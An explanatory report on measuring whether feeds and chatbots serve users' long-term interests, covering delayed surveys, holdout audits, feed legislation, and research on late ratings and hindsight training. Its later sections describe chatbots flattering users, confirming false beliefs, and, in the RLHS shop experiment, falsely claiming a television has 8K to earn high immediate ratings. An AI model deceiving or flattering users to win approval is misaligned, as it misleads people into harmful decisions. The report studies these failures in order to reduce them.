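To survey users about the posts affected by a feed change, a company has to find the places in both groups' feeds where the old and new versions would show different posts, and ask both groups about those. If it asked only people who had seen posts from the new version, it would have nothing to compare their answers with.

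A tiny average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average fall of 0.05 across all users could be a fall of 0.5 for a tenth of them and no change for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of dieting videos, which may be harmless to most viewers but not to someone with an eating disorder. If the company can identify the group at risk beforehand, it needs only about 92 answers from that group on each version to detect a fall of 0.5.

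A company can ask users about their recent experiences, which is a broader question than one about a single post and a narrower one than a question about the whole service. Meta's TRIPS survey asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had met bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In 2020, Instagram compared users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common. A question about satisfaction would not have shown this difference. One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but could hardly raise their general well-being.

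For changes that affect how long people stay, the best compromise seems to be asking users the next morning about the whole session. The question is close enough to the change for the answers to shift, and it covers what people regret.

### When a short test points the wrong way

Companies could avoid much of this trouble if short tests reliably predicted long-run results, and the tests usually do predict at least the direction. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not consider reversals of direction a common problem. In 95% of the 200 A/B tests that Netflix researchers examined, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other.

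A 5% disagreement rate would change 500 decisions a year at a company that runs 10,000 tests. The participants suspected that published work exaggerates reversals because they make interesting stories. But company records may understate them, because teams usually stop a test early if it looks very bad. A change that loses users for a month and wins them back over a year is rarely tested long enough to show the recovery. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce.

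Participants named three areas where reversals are more common:

- Changes to the quality or relevance of content.
- Aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away.
- Some pricing tests, such as those for holiday lets, where the best price for a night depends on how far ahead the guest books.

The best-documented cases concern quality. The table sets the YouTube and Facebook ranking changes from the first section beside two others.

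| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower | Watch time down after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removes many quality terms for a random group | Most activity measures up after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher after a year |
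| Bing deliberately makes its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their queries | People come back less often |

In the Facebook holdout, switching off the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest effect. A misleading headline gets a click immediately but slightly reduces the reader's trust, and that loss shows only after many headlines. The evidence for the two ranking changes is limited. Cunningham and colleagues trace the YouTube result to an account by Goodrow in a 2018 book by John Doerr, and the two-year result at Facebook to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Neither result comes with a margin of error.

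Still, a team following the usual two-week rule would have mistakenly abandoned YouTube's demotion, and a team looking at Facebook's first month would have mistakenly removed its protections against clickbait.

Return visits respond slowly to product changes, even when the direction of the effect stays the same. Workshop participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds smoothly at that rate, a two-week test shows about 28% of it. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, changing the number of adverts could have more than twice as much effect after a year as after two months, so a company that weighed the extra revenue against only the early loss of listeners could easily choose too many adverts.

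An early survey might warn of such losses before people leave, but to find out, a company has to run at least a few long experiments and check whether answers from the first two weeks predicted what happened later. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate predictors often fail to beat the simplest one, the short-run change in the measure the company cares about. A company also needs at least as many long experiments as there are terms in its predictor, which favours a single question over an index of ten. A relationship learned from one kind of product change may also not hold for another. One participant described a case where activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

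A late survey is therefore poor value for most of the thousands of tests a company runs, because the early numbers and the continuous survey are usually enough. It is worth running when a change affects the quality of content, the number of adverts or the price, because early usage is most likely to mislead in those cases.

A survey is also worth running when a change lengthens sessions. The workshop participants agreed that short and long tests match, but they were discussing usage and revenue, so their agreement is little evidence of whether users are better off. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people can keep returning to moreish content even as they get less out of it. A two-year holdout that measured only usage would then match the two-week test, and the change would look like a success in both. A longer test can replace a survey when poor quality eventually drives people away,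 but if they stay and wish they hadn't, the only way to find out is to ask them.

### When the answers and the revenue disagree

Companies readily adopt survey measures that also raise retention. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that some of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and others did not, depending partly on the wording. If a company keeps only the questions that predict retention, the answers will mainly be an early forecast of return visits and will rarely contradict the retention data. That test would have ruled out "worth your time", which did not help Meta predict who would return the next day, although it is one of the few questions that could reveal that people were returning to something they didn't much value.

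A change is hard to judge when it produces a lasting 1% increase in visits but lowers "worth your time" ratings by 0.05 points. The company has to decide how much of one it will give up for the other. Moehring and colleagues argue that incentives, more than technical barriers, are the main reason platforms rarely make that trade in users' favour. Advertisers pay for large audiences, and investors reward quarterly growth. Facebook faced a similar choice in 2020, when demoting posts that users called bad for the world reduced how often people opened the app.

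Matt Motyl, an adviser to the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, is more optimistic. In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, he cites internal research at Meta to argue that better experiences tend to help long-term growth. The two views fit different problems. Cutting clickbait probably does help long-term growth, as the reversals suggest, while cutting late-night scrolling may never do so. Companies also have reasons besides retention to care about quality, since advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press can all make a bad product expensive.

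Elon Musk, who owns X, has said that the company aims to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". X can log the time people spend on the site, but not whether they regret it, so an outsider can't assess the claim without knowing what question people answered, when they answered it, and how the company estimated regret for everyone else. Even if X measures the total perfectly, it is a weak safeguard because it can rise while users regret more of their time. A user who spends an hour on the site and regrets 20 minutes contributes 2,400 unregretted seconds. If the feed keeps her there for two hours and she regrets one of them, she contributes 3,600, half as many again, although she regrets three times as much time. Publishing the share of time users regret alongside the total would reveal the problem.

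### Checks from outside the company

Moehring and colleagues propose requiring companies to run the audit described above and publish the results. Each year, a platform would set aside a new holdout group of users and keep the product's design unchanged for them for at least 12 months, except for changes that prevent direct harm without raising engagement or revenue. It would then compare the holdout group with other users on retention, reported experience, and measures of harm and benefit such as well-being.

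An outside auditor would examine both versions, because a company can make its progress look better by neglecting the holdout. For instance, if it stops retraining the old feed's models, that feed will get worse and the new one will seem to have improved. Platforms would also publish the measures they use to judge their product teams, because a team whose goals are all about usage has little reason to care about a survey, however much weight the survey has in the ranking formula.

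The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) turns these ideas into draft legislation. It defines long-term user value as outcomes that match a person's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", expressed through what it calls high-value data. This includes survey answers, predictions based on them, and users' settings, but not likes, dislikes, comments or viewing time. A platform that personalises its feed would have to set the default to maximise at least one measure of long-term value and publish yearly holdout results on those measures.

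The draft law lets platforms choose the measure, which could undo much of its purpose. A company could ask people how likely they are to return, as Meta did in *Retentive Relevance*, and argue that the answers express a forward-looking preference. It could then legally maximise something close to retention. Search queries and chatbot prompts also count as high-value data, although people often type them on impulse. Requiring every platform to ask the same question, such as whether the past week's use was worth the time, would partly fix this and allow comparisons between companies.

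Outside surveys can provide such comparisons without any company data. Moehring and colleagues suggest polling people about regret, and cite a 2024 Harris Poll that reportedly found that almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted that of YouTube or Netflix. Regretting a product's invention is different from regretting one's own use of it, since a teenager may wish that nobody had Snapchat and still have good reason to use it while all her friends do.

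The Neely Center has asked a panel of American adults the same questions since early 2023. It asks users of each service whether, in the past 28 days, they were negatively affected by something there, saw content they considered bad for the world, had a meaningful connection with someone, or learned something useful. In the wave that ended in January 2025, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users reported seeing content that was bad for the world, the two highest rates among the 16 services compared. YouTube had the highest share of users who reported learning something useful, at 50.9%.

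These questions are delayed, concrete and independent of the companies, but they don't cover regret or whether the time was well spent. They also can't show whether a product decision caused a change. The share of X users who said they had learned something useful rose by 9.1% over the two years, and Motyl suggests that the 2024 election may be part of the reason. The rise could also be due to dissatisfied people leaving, since X lost more than a quarter of its monthly users among American adults in the same period. The margins of error are also wide, about eight percentage points for the change in learning on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. A panel like this can show that one service has a worse record than another, but a company would need its own holdout to find out why.

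### What the law requires

Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act took effect on 1 July 2025 (Minnesota Statutes, *325M.30 Citation*, 2024). It requires a platform to explain publicly how it assesses users' expressed preferences and the quality of content, and how much weight these have in ranking compared with other signals (Minnesota Statutes, *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms*, 2025). The platform must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the effect on how much people viewed or engaged with content that users rate as high or low quality, or that fits or conflicts with their stated preferences.

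At the scale Sigerson and colleagues describe, that could mean tens of thousands of experiments a year from a single company, too many for the public to read, though perhaps not for researchers to analyse. The act has two larger gaps. It requires platforms to disclose how they use people's judgments, but not to use those judgments or ask for more. It also sets no minimum length for an experiment, so platforms can comply by reporting two-week results, even for changes whose effects later reverse.

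The Minnesota Legislature's bill *SF 4380* (2026) would go further. It closely follows the Knight-Georgetown draft and would require 12-month holdouts, yearly publication, an outside audit, and default feeds set to maximise long-term user value. Users could claim at least $5,000 each per violation. For the House version, track.mn's *HF3980* lists only its introduction and referral to a committee on 5 March 2026. A similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3454* (2026), reached the state's Senate in February. A narrower Alabama bill covers transparency and user choice but has no holdouts, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out.

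Such laws may not survive in court. Moehring and colleagues describe a federal appeals court ruling that a Californian law probably violated the First Amendment by forcing platforms to disclose their moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech. In a separate Californian case in late 2024, a district judge distinguished the parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view from those that are merely functional, such as optimising for time spent. By that reasoning, a rule about holdouts and team goals seems safer than one about how a company judges quality. European law avoids the American free-speech problem but requires little on this point. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, but the disclosures that Moehring and colleagues examined revealed nothing about how companies measure success.

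Minnesota's legislature passed a social media law in 2026. *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* leaves the disclosures on quality and experiments unchanged and adds one on how platforms estimate users' ages. It also bans feeds that rely on personal information for children aged 15 or younger. The law defines personal information broadly, so the ban probably covers a feed ranked by a child's own survey answers as well as one ranked by viewing time. The bill SF 4380 would instead require any personalised feed for minors to serve their long-term value by default.

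## Asking chatbot users again after they have acted on an answer

Minnesota's law requires platforms to report how their experiments changed the viewing of posts that users rate highly. A chatbot company would struggle to produce such a figure, because a chatbot writes each answer for one person. A video service can learn from a thousand viewers whether a clip about dripping taps was worth watching, but the chatbot company can get at most one opinion of the answer that sent the shopper to buy headphones for her old laptop, and it has to ask her for it.

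### One conversation, several purposes

People often use one conversation for several things, and some may turn out better than others. Someone who asks for a travel plan may like the suggested sights, ignore the timetable and find the hotel prices out of date. If a survey asks only how good the conversation was, the traveller has to combine these into one rating, and the company can't tell which part to fix.

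The value of an answer also depends on what the person does next. A cover letter or piece of code is of little use until someone sends or runs it, which usually happens where the chatbot company can't see. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. But the end of a conversation alone doesn't show this, because people stop typing both when their problem is solved and when they give up.

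Hinge could not see when its users went on dates, so it waited until they had swapped phone numbers before surveying them. A chatbot company needs a similar sign that a user has probably acted on an answer.

### How BITE decides when to ask

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, used email as that sign. They built BITE, an extension for the Chrome browser that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and collects two ratings of the same conversation. It goes through five steps:

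1. **Topic detection.** A language model that the researchers ran themselves, Meta's Llama 3.1, assigns the conversation to one of nine topics in which people tend to act on advice, such as shopping, travel, homework, job applications and relationships. BITE ignores everything else.
2. **First rating.** A pop-up asks the user to rate the answer on five-point scales, including its usefulness, clarity, accuracy, relevance, trustworthiness and harmlessness. Users can dismiss it.
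3. **Matching to a later email.** When the user opens a message in Gmail, the same model assigns a topic to it. If the topic matches an earlier conversation, BITE compares the words in the two.
4. **Second rating.** If the words overlap enough, BITE shows the user the original question and answer, with a summary of related browsing. It asks whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether the user would now rate it differently.
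5. **Consent.** BITE records the sites, page titles and times of visits, but keeps them in the user's browser. At the second rating it asks permission to share only the browsing between the conversation and the email.

Asking for consent this late is a good idea because people can look at a particular two-day window and judge whether they mind sharing it. When they install the extension, they can't know what they will be browsing later. Three participants wanted even finer control, such as choosing which addresses to share.

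The matching step is weaker. BITE divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either, and requires the result, called Jaccard similarity, to be above 0.5. Suppose a conversation about hotels contains 300 different words and the booking confirmation contains 60, all of which also appear in the conversation. The similarity is 60/300, or 0.2, so BITE would not ask again, even though it was built to detect events like this booking. An email can pass only if it has more than half as many different words as the conversation, so the rule works much better for long messages that the chatbot helped write than for receipts.

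The topic labels are also imperfect. In a test on 200 everyday conversations, the Llama model chose the right label 77% of the time. If it does equally well on emails and its errors are independent, it will label both the conversation and the email correctly only about 59% of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the matching can miss related emails and pick up unrelated ones, and they treat an email as a hint, not proof, that the person acted.

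### What eight people changed their minds about

Eight people used BITE for two weeks during their normal work. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first (median 47.9, standard deviation 11.9). This delay varied surprisingly little, given that it should depend on when an email happens to arrive.

| Rating | Rose | Fell | Average change | *p* |
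|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People became more critical on every measure, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Of the 71 pairs of clarity ratings, 29 fell and none rose, yet *p* is 0.068. It would be much lower if the pairs were independent, but eight people gave all of them, and the researchers probably compared people rather than conversations. The usual formula for their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gives exactly 0.068 when four people's averages all fall by different amounts. If that is what happened, the clarity result reflects changes in only four people's ratings.

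The trust result (*p* = 0.045) needs similar caution. Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result even if nothing has changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues rightly call their findings exploratory.

The interviews are more informative about why people revised their ratings. One participant, an estate agent, had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently in an email to colleagues. She lowered her rating after one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed, which she could not have learned by reflecting on the answer that day. Delayed ratings can also be higher. Another participant raised his ratings of relevance and accuracy after he discussed a school project and then read several research papers.

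A third participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she began to discount its praise. That is useful for her, but it means her ratings may have fallen partly because of the surveys themselves. The second prompt also asked people directly whether they would change their rating, which suggests to them that they might want to.

A larger study could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would rate an answer only immediately, the second only after acting on it, and the third at both times. If the second and third groups gave similar late ratings, the early question had not affected the later rating. A fourth group would rate the answer immediately and again after two days, regardless of whether an email had arrived. Its ratings would show how much of the change came from acting and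 how much from the passage of time.

The study shows that such a system can work: people install it, keep using their chatbots and, when paid between $40 and $100 for the fortnight, often answer a second time. It can't show how often chatbot users in general change their minds. Six of the eight participants were students or worked at a university, and all were under 35. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and shopping made up 9.6%, or about 17. If shopping conversations led to a second rating as often as the rest, the study contains about seven cases like the shopper's.

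Homework is also an odd test of delayed judgment. A student may wait two weeks for a mark, so after 44 hours she can report whether the answer seemed right when she checked it, but not whether her teacher thought it was good. She may not know for months whether she learned anything. BITE also missed conversations on phones, where people may ask about other things.

### Claude users who seemed to act on the advice

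Anthropic has far more data but no second rating from users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), its study with the University of Toronto, looked for "disempowerment" and found that people rated potentially harmful conversations favourably. It distinguishes three ways a conversation might weaken someone's judgment. The conversation can give the person false beliefs (reality distortion), replace their own sense of what matters (value judgment distortion), or lead them to act against that sense (action distortion).

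The researchers flagged conversations automatically, so that nobody had to read them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as ordinary coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. When the grade was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as the user expressing regret or reporting that they had acted on a false belief.

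Opus's grades fell within one level of a human grader's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If a person grades a conversation mild and the model grades it moderate, they count as agreeing, even though the analysis of ratings includes only one of those levels. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, or about one in 1,300. Signs of actual harm appeared in 0.048% for false beliefs (about 720 conversations) and 0.018% for actions (about 270). These harm figures are minimums, because someone who sends a disastrous message that the chatbot wrote is counted only if they return to the same conversation and mention it.

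The ratings come from a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to mark with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above the average for all rated conversations |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
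| Signs that the user had adopted a value judgment not their own | Below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Below average |

People liked conversations that could harm them, but liked them less once some harm had occurred. The exception was people who adopted false beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, those who appeared to act on such beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. Many had come to believe in conspiracies or coordinated surveillance, and most expressed continued belief and no regret, so they had no reason to give Claude a thumbs-down.

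The two lower rows do not prove that people judge advice more harshly after acting on it. Opus often identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that tend to give a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues give this explanation for the low ratings. People who acted on Claude's advice and were pleased would not have been in those rows. The study also compares different conversations, with one rating each, rather than the same person's opinion before and after acting on the advice.

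A high thumbs-up rate does not necessarily carry over into training, either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to tempt a model into harmful answers, drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a standard preference model, the kind used to score answers during training, choose the best. Harmful answers were about as common among its choices as among all the responses, so the preference model did not favor them, as users did in the thumbs data, but it did not filter them out.

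### Flattering advice and the rating it earns

Experiments that randomly assign answers to people can separate the effect of an answer from the sort of person who asks for it, which the Claude data can't do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

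Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of flattering answers. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the second whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on seven-point scales.

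| Participant's answer | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that collected these ratings would train towards the flattering version, which would probably also get more return visits. The effects are smaller for people's own quarrels, perhaps because they knew the other side of the story, but they are all in the same direction. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

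Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the effect of criticism rather than flattery. They also took every measurement right after the exchange, and did not ask participants a month later whether they had made up with their friend or what they now thought of the advice.

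A late rating of the advice might not have exposed the problem anyway. If a chatbot persuades a user that she was right, she is less likely to apologise to her friend, so she may never learn that an apology would have been welcome. If the friendship ends, she can blame the friend and still think the advice was excellent. For personal advice, a company would learn more by asking what happened ("Have you two spoken since?") than by asking for a second score.

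### A breakup chatbot, one week later

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, asked users what happened. Their chatbot, overit, is almost the opposite of the flattering one. In a conversation of about 20 minutes, it looks for a painful belief, such as "I'll never find love again", asks for the evidence for and against it, and suggests other ways to see the breakup. Some users found its directness uncomfortable, while others valued it.

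Researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to the chatbot overit once or only to fill in surveys. Everyone answered a 16-question scale of breakup distress at the start and was invited to answer it again seven days later. Among those who did, distress fell by 9.23 points in the chatbot group and 3.68 in the survey-only group, a difference of 5.55. In a further survey after about five weeks, the difference in improvement was down to 2.58 points. The chatbot users had not relapsed, but the survey-only group had continued to improve.

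Of the 254 participants, 171 completed the seven-day survey, so the trial lost 32.7% of them within a week. The two groups lost similar shares, which is reassuring, but people may have left each group for different reasons. If the 42 missing chatbot users improved only as much as the average person without a chatbot, the advantage shrinks from 5.55 points to about 3.6. If they didn't improve at all, and the missing people in the other group were typical of it, the advantage is about 2.3. The chatbot probably helped, but the size of the benefit depends on how the missing participants fared.

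The trial can't show that questioning participants' beliefs made a difference, because the comparison group had no chatbot and an ordinary sympathetic one might have worked as well. The chatbot group also saw their distress score in the app, which may have influenced their later answers. The breakups had happened 17.8 months earlier on average, so most participants were well past the most painful period.

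A company planning to ask its users again can learn most from the study's comparison group. After a week, 68.5% of the people who had never spoken to the chatbot also felt less distress. If Menzel and colleagues had only asked chatbot users whether they felt better, 84.8% would have shown an improvement, although most of them would probably have improved without the chatbot. A late question about how someone's life is going needs a comparison group that got a different answer or none, but a late question about the answer itself ("Was the policy it described still in force?") often doesn't need one.

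### What the companies say they measure

After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That August, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had changed how it used feedback, but it has not said what it asks people, how long it waits or how much their responses count. OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dealt with people's social and emotional state, so a company couldn't use it to learn which chatbot answers had worked.

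OpenAI's August post also shows a pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The pop-up is harmless as a reminder but would make a poor survey question, because "This was helpful" could refer to the conversation or to the reminder, and there is no button for users whose session didn't help.

Anthropic describes the gap between how people see these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards as a core part of the challenge. For future research, it recommends user interviews, randomised trials and analysis that follows people across several conversations.

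Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described surveying users days later about a particular answer, and no other chatbot company seems to have published an example. There is less evidence about Google and Microsoft, and any of these companies may run such surveys privately.

Chatbot companies could probably get enough replies to such a survey. Even at Google's 2% response rate, a million invitations to look back at an answer from the previous week would bring 20,000 replies. If three in ten of those people had acted on the answer, 6,000 could say how it turned out. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so OpenAI could repeat the survey often without pestering anyone.

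Instead of using an email-matching rule, the company could also end advice conversations with a short prompt asking whether the user plans to act on the advice, and roughly when. After that date, a follow-up would show the original answer and ask which part the person used and how it turned out. People who hadn't acted yet could say so and choose another date. This copies the best feature of Hinge's survey and fixes its main flaw, its reliance on an average delay of four days.

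It is hard to keep conversations long enough for a late follow-up. Anthropic retains ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited period, which protects privacy but also limits how late it can show someone the original answer. That period is probably long enough to ask a shopper about a purchase a week later, but not to ask about a career move that takes two years to go wrong. Companies that run other services besides a chatbot may instead be tempted to link too much user data. Google operates both Gemini and Gmail, so it could connect a conversation to a later receipt without a browser extension and without the user noticing. It would be worth asking users' permission for each event, as BITE does, even though Google would have no technical need to.

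## Training a chatbot on judgments made in hindsight

A chatbot company that asks shoppers how its advice turned out can train on the replies so that the next version gives fewer answers that people regret. If too few replies come in, or they come too slowly, it can train on simulated outcomes instead. It can also use the real replies only to decide whether to accept a new version.

| | Train on real late answers | Train on simulated outcomes | Use real late answers only to approve a release |
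|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | What happened to people who replied | What a model predicts would happen | What happened to people who replied |
| Main cost | Hundreds of thousands of invitations, often millions | Computing time | Invitations for every release |
| Delay | Days or weeks before training | Almost none | Days or weeks before launch |
| Exposure to gaming | High, because the chatbot learns to exploit errors in the reward | Lower for false promises, but the simulator's errors remain | Low, unless staff keep adjusting the model until it passes |

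The most developed research uses simulation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which an evaluator sees a simulated result of following the chatbot's advice before judging that advice.

### What the shopper expects and what she gets

Liang and colleagues observe that the value of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it. An evaluator who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess what will happen, and the chatbot's words influence that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes, whether or not those hopes are justified.

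To measure how well a purchase really went, they give it a score, which they call true utility:

- If the customer buys nothing, the score is 0.
- If the item lacks a feature she said she needed, the score is −1.
- If the item has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price she paid.

If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another suitable one, her score is 400/500, or 0.8. If she buys a television without the feature she needs, her score is −1, whatever the price. The measure penalizes unsuitable purchases more heavily than overpaying, since a customer who pays double for a suitable one still scores 0.5.

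Suppose the shop sells only one pair of headphones, which has a 30% chance of working with the shopper's old laptop. Buying is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average. If the chatbot gives her the true odds, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it assures her that the headphones will work and she becomes 95% confident, she expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so she buys them.

| What the chatbot tells her | Value she expects when the chat ends | Average value of what she then does |
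|---|---|---|
| The true odds | 0 | 0 |
| That the headphones will work | 0.9 | −0.4 |

A rating at the end of the chat favours the false assurance, and a rating based on the result favours the truth. Liang and colleagues call the two quantities foresight value and hindsight value. In slightly simplified notation:

foresight value = E[*U*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from *b*(*s* | *z*)

hindsight value = E[*U*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from *P*(*s* | *w*)

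Here *s* is the facts, such as whether the headphones work with the laptop, and *z* is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is the utility she can expect if she acts on that state of mind when the facts are *s*, and E means the average over the possible facts. The formulas differ only in where the facts come from. For the foresight value, they come from *b*, the shopper's beliefs, which depend on *z* and therefore on what the chatbot told her. For the hindsight value, they come from *P*, a simulator that uses information *w*, which doesn't include the conversation.

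In both formulas, a false claim can change what the shopper does because *z* determines whether she buys. In the hindsight formula, the claim can't change whether the headphones work, so the chatbot gains nothing by making her more hopeful unless buying is the better choice according to the simulator.

This can hold even when the simulator is inaccurate, but its errors still matter. If it puts the chance that the headphones work at 45%, buying is worth −0.1 and training still won't reward the false assurance. If it puts the chance at 60%, buying is worth 0.2 and training will reward the assurance. The chatbot will learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates, but it can't cause those errors through what it says as long as the conversation is kept out of the simulator's prompt. A language model that has just read that the headphones work with any laptop may well predict that they do.

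Liang and colleagues also work out how much an evaluator can miss by looking at too short a period. Let each day count for a fraction *γ* of the day before, and let the value of a day vary by at most *R*. After seeing *N* days of consequences, an evaluator comparing two chatbots can still be missing a difference of up to

*γ*^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − *γ*)

With *γ* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the largest possible difference over all time is 10. At *N* = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF, the evaluator could be missing up to 9 of that. This maximum falls to 4.3 after a week and 0.4 after a month. A company can use the formula as a rough guide to how long to wait, although for most kinds of advice it would have to guess *γ*.

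### A simulated shop

Each training example was a visit to an online shop with three options from one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Every option had a price and eight features, and the shop's list described each feature as a good version, a poor version or unspecified. Only the chatbot could see the whole list, so the customer had to ask about the one feature she needed.

Liang and colleagues used two small Llama models from Meta as the chatbots and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as both the customer and the simulator. Training went as follows:

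1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. In each shop, it buys one of the options or nothing.
3. In the hindsight version, it then learns whether what it bought has the required feature. In the standard version, it learns nothing more.
4. It chooses the shop whose service it found more satisfactory.
5. The researchers train the chatbot towards the conversations that won.

They collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, then repeated the process for restaurant recommendations and online courses. For the last step they tried two common methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then updates the chatbot to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model.

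The table gives the results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| What the customer knew when judging | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| The outcome, from the larger simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The outcome, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot with standard training averaged −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of its customers bought something unsuitable, yet its ratings were almost perfect. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Of the three televisions listed, two had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the third, at $1,010, had no resolution given. The chatbot with standard training recommended the third and claimed that it had 8K. The one with hindsight training correctly recommended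 the $1,438 set.

Training the chatbots only on shopping also changed how they handled other tasks. On a set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after standard training and 0.50 after hindsight training. Hindsight training also raised its refusal rate for requests for private information from 62% to 71%. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the model learned to make things up less in general, not just about shopping.

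### Two hundred real shoppers

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the standard chatbot and ten used the hindsight-trained one. Participants asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their assigned requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

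| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings differ by only 0.05 points, well within the margin of error. By the usual rule for A/B tests, detecting a difference that small would have taken about 6,400 people per chatbot, and the difference, if real, would have favoured the misleading chatbot. The second ratings differ by 1.06 points, which about 26 people per chatbot would be enough to detect, so a company choosing between these two models would learn far more from a few dozen informed ratings than from thousands of immediate ones.

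The significance tests probably overstate the certainty because they treat participants as independent. Participants in each scenario drew on the same pre-generated chatbot replies, and the comparison covers only ten scenarios. Hindsight training did better fairly consistently across those scenarios, which matters more than the very small *p*-values.
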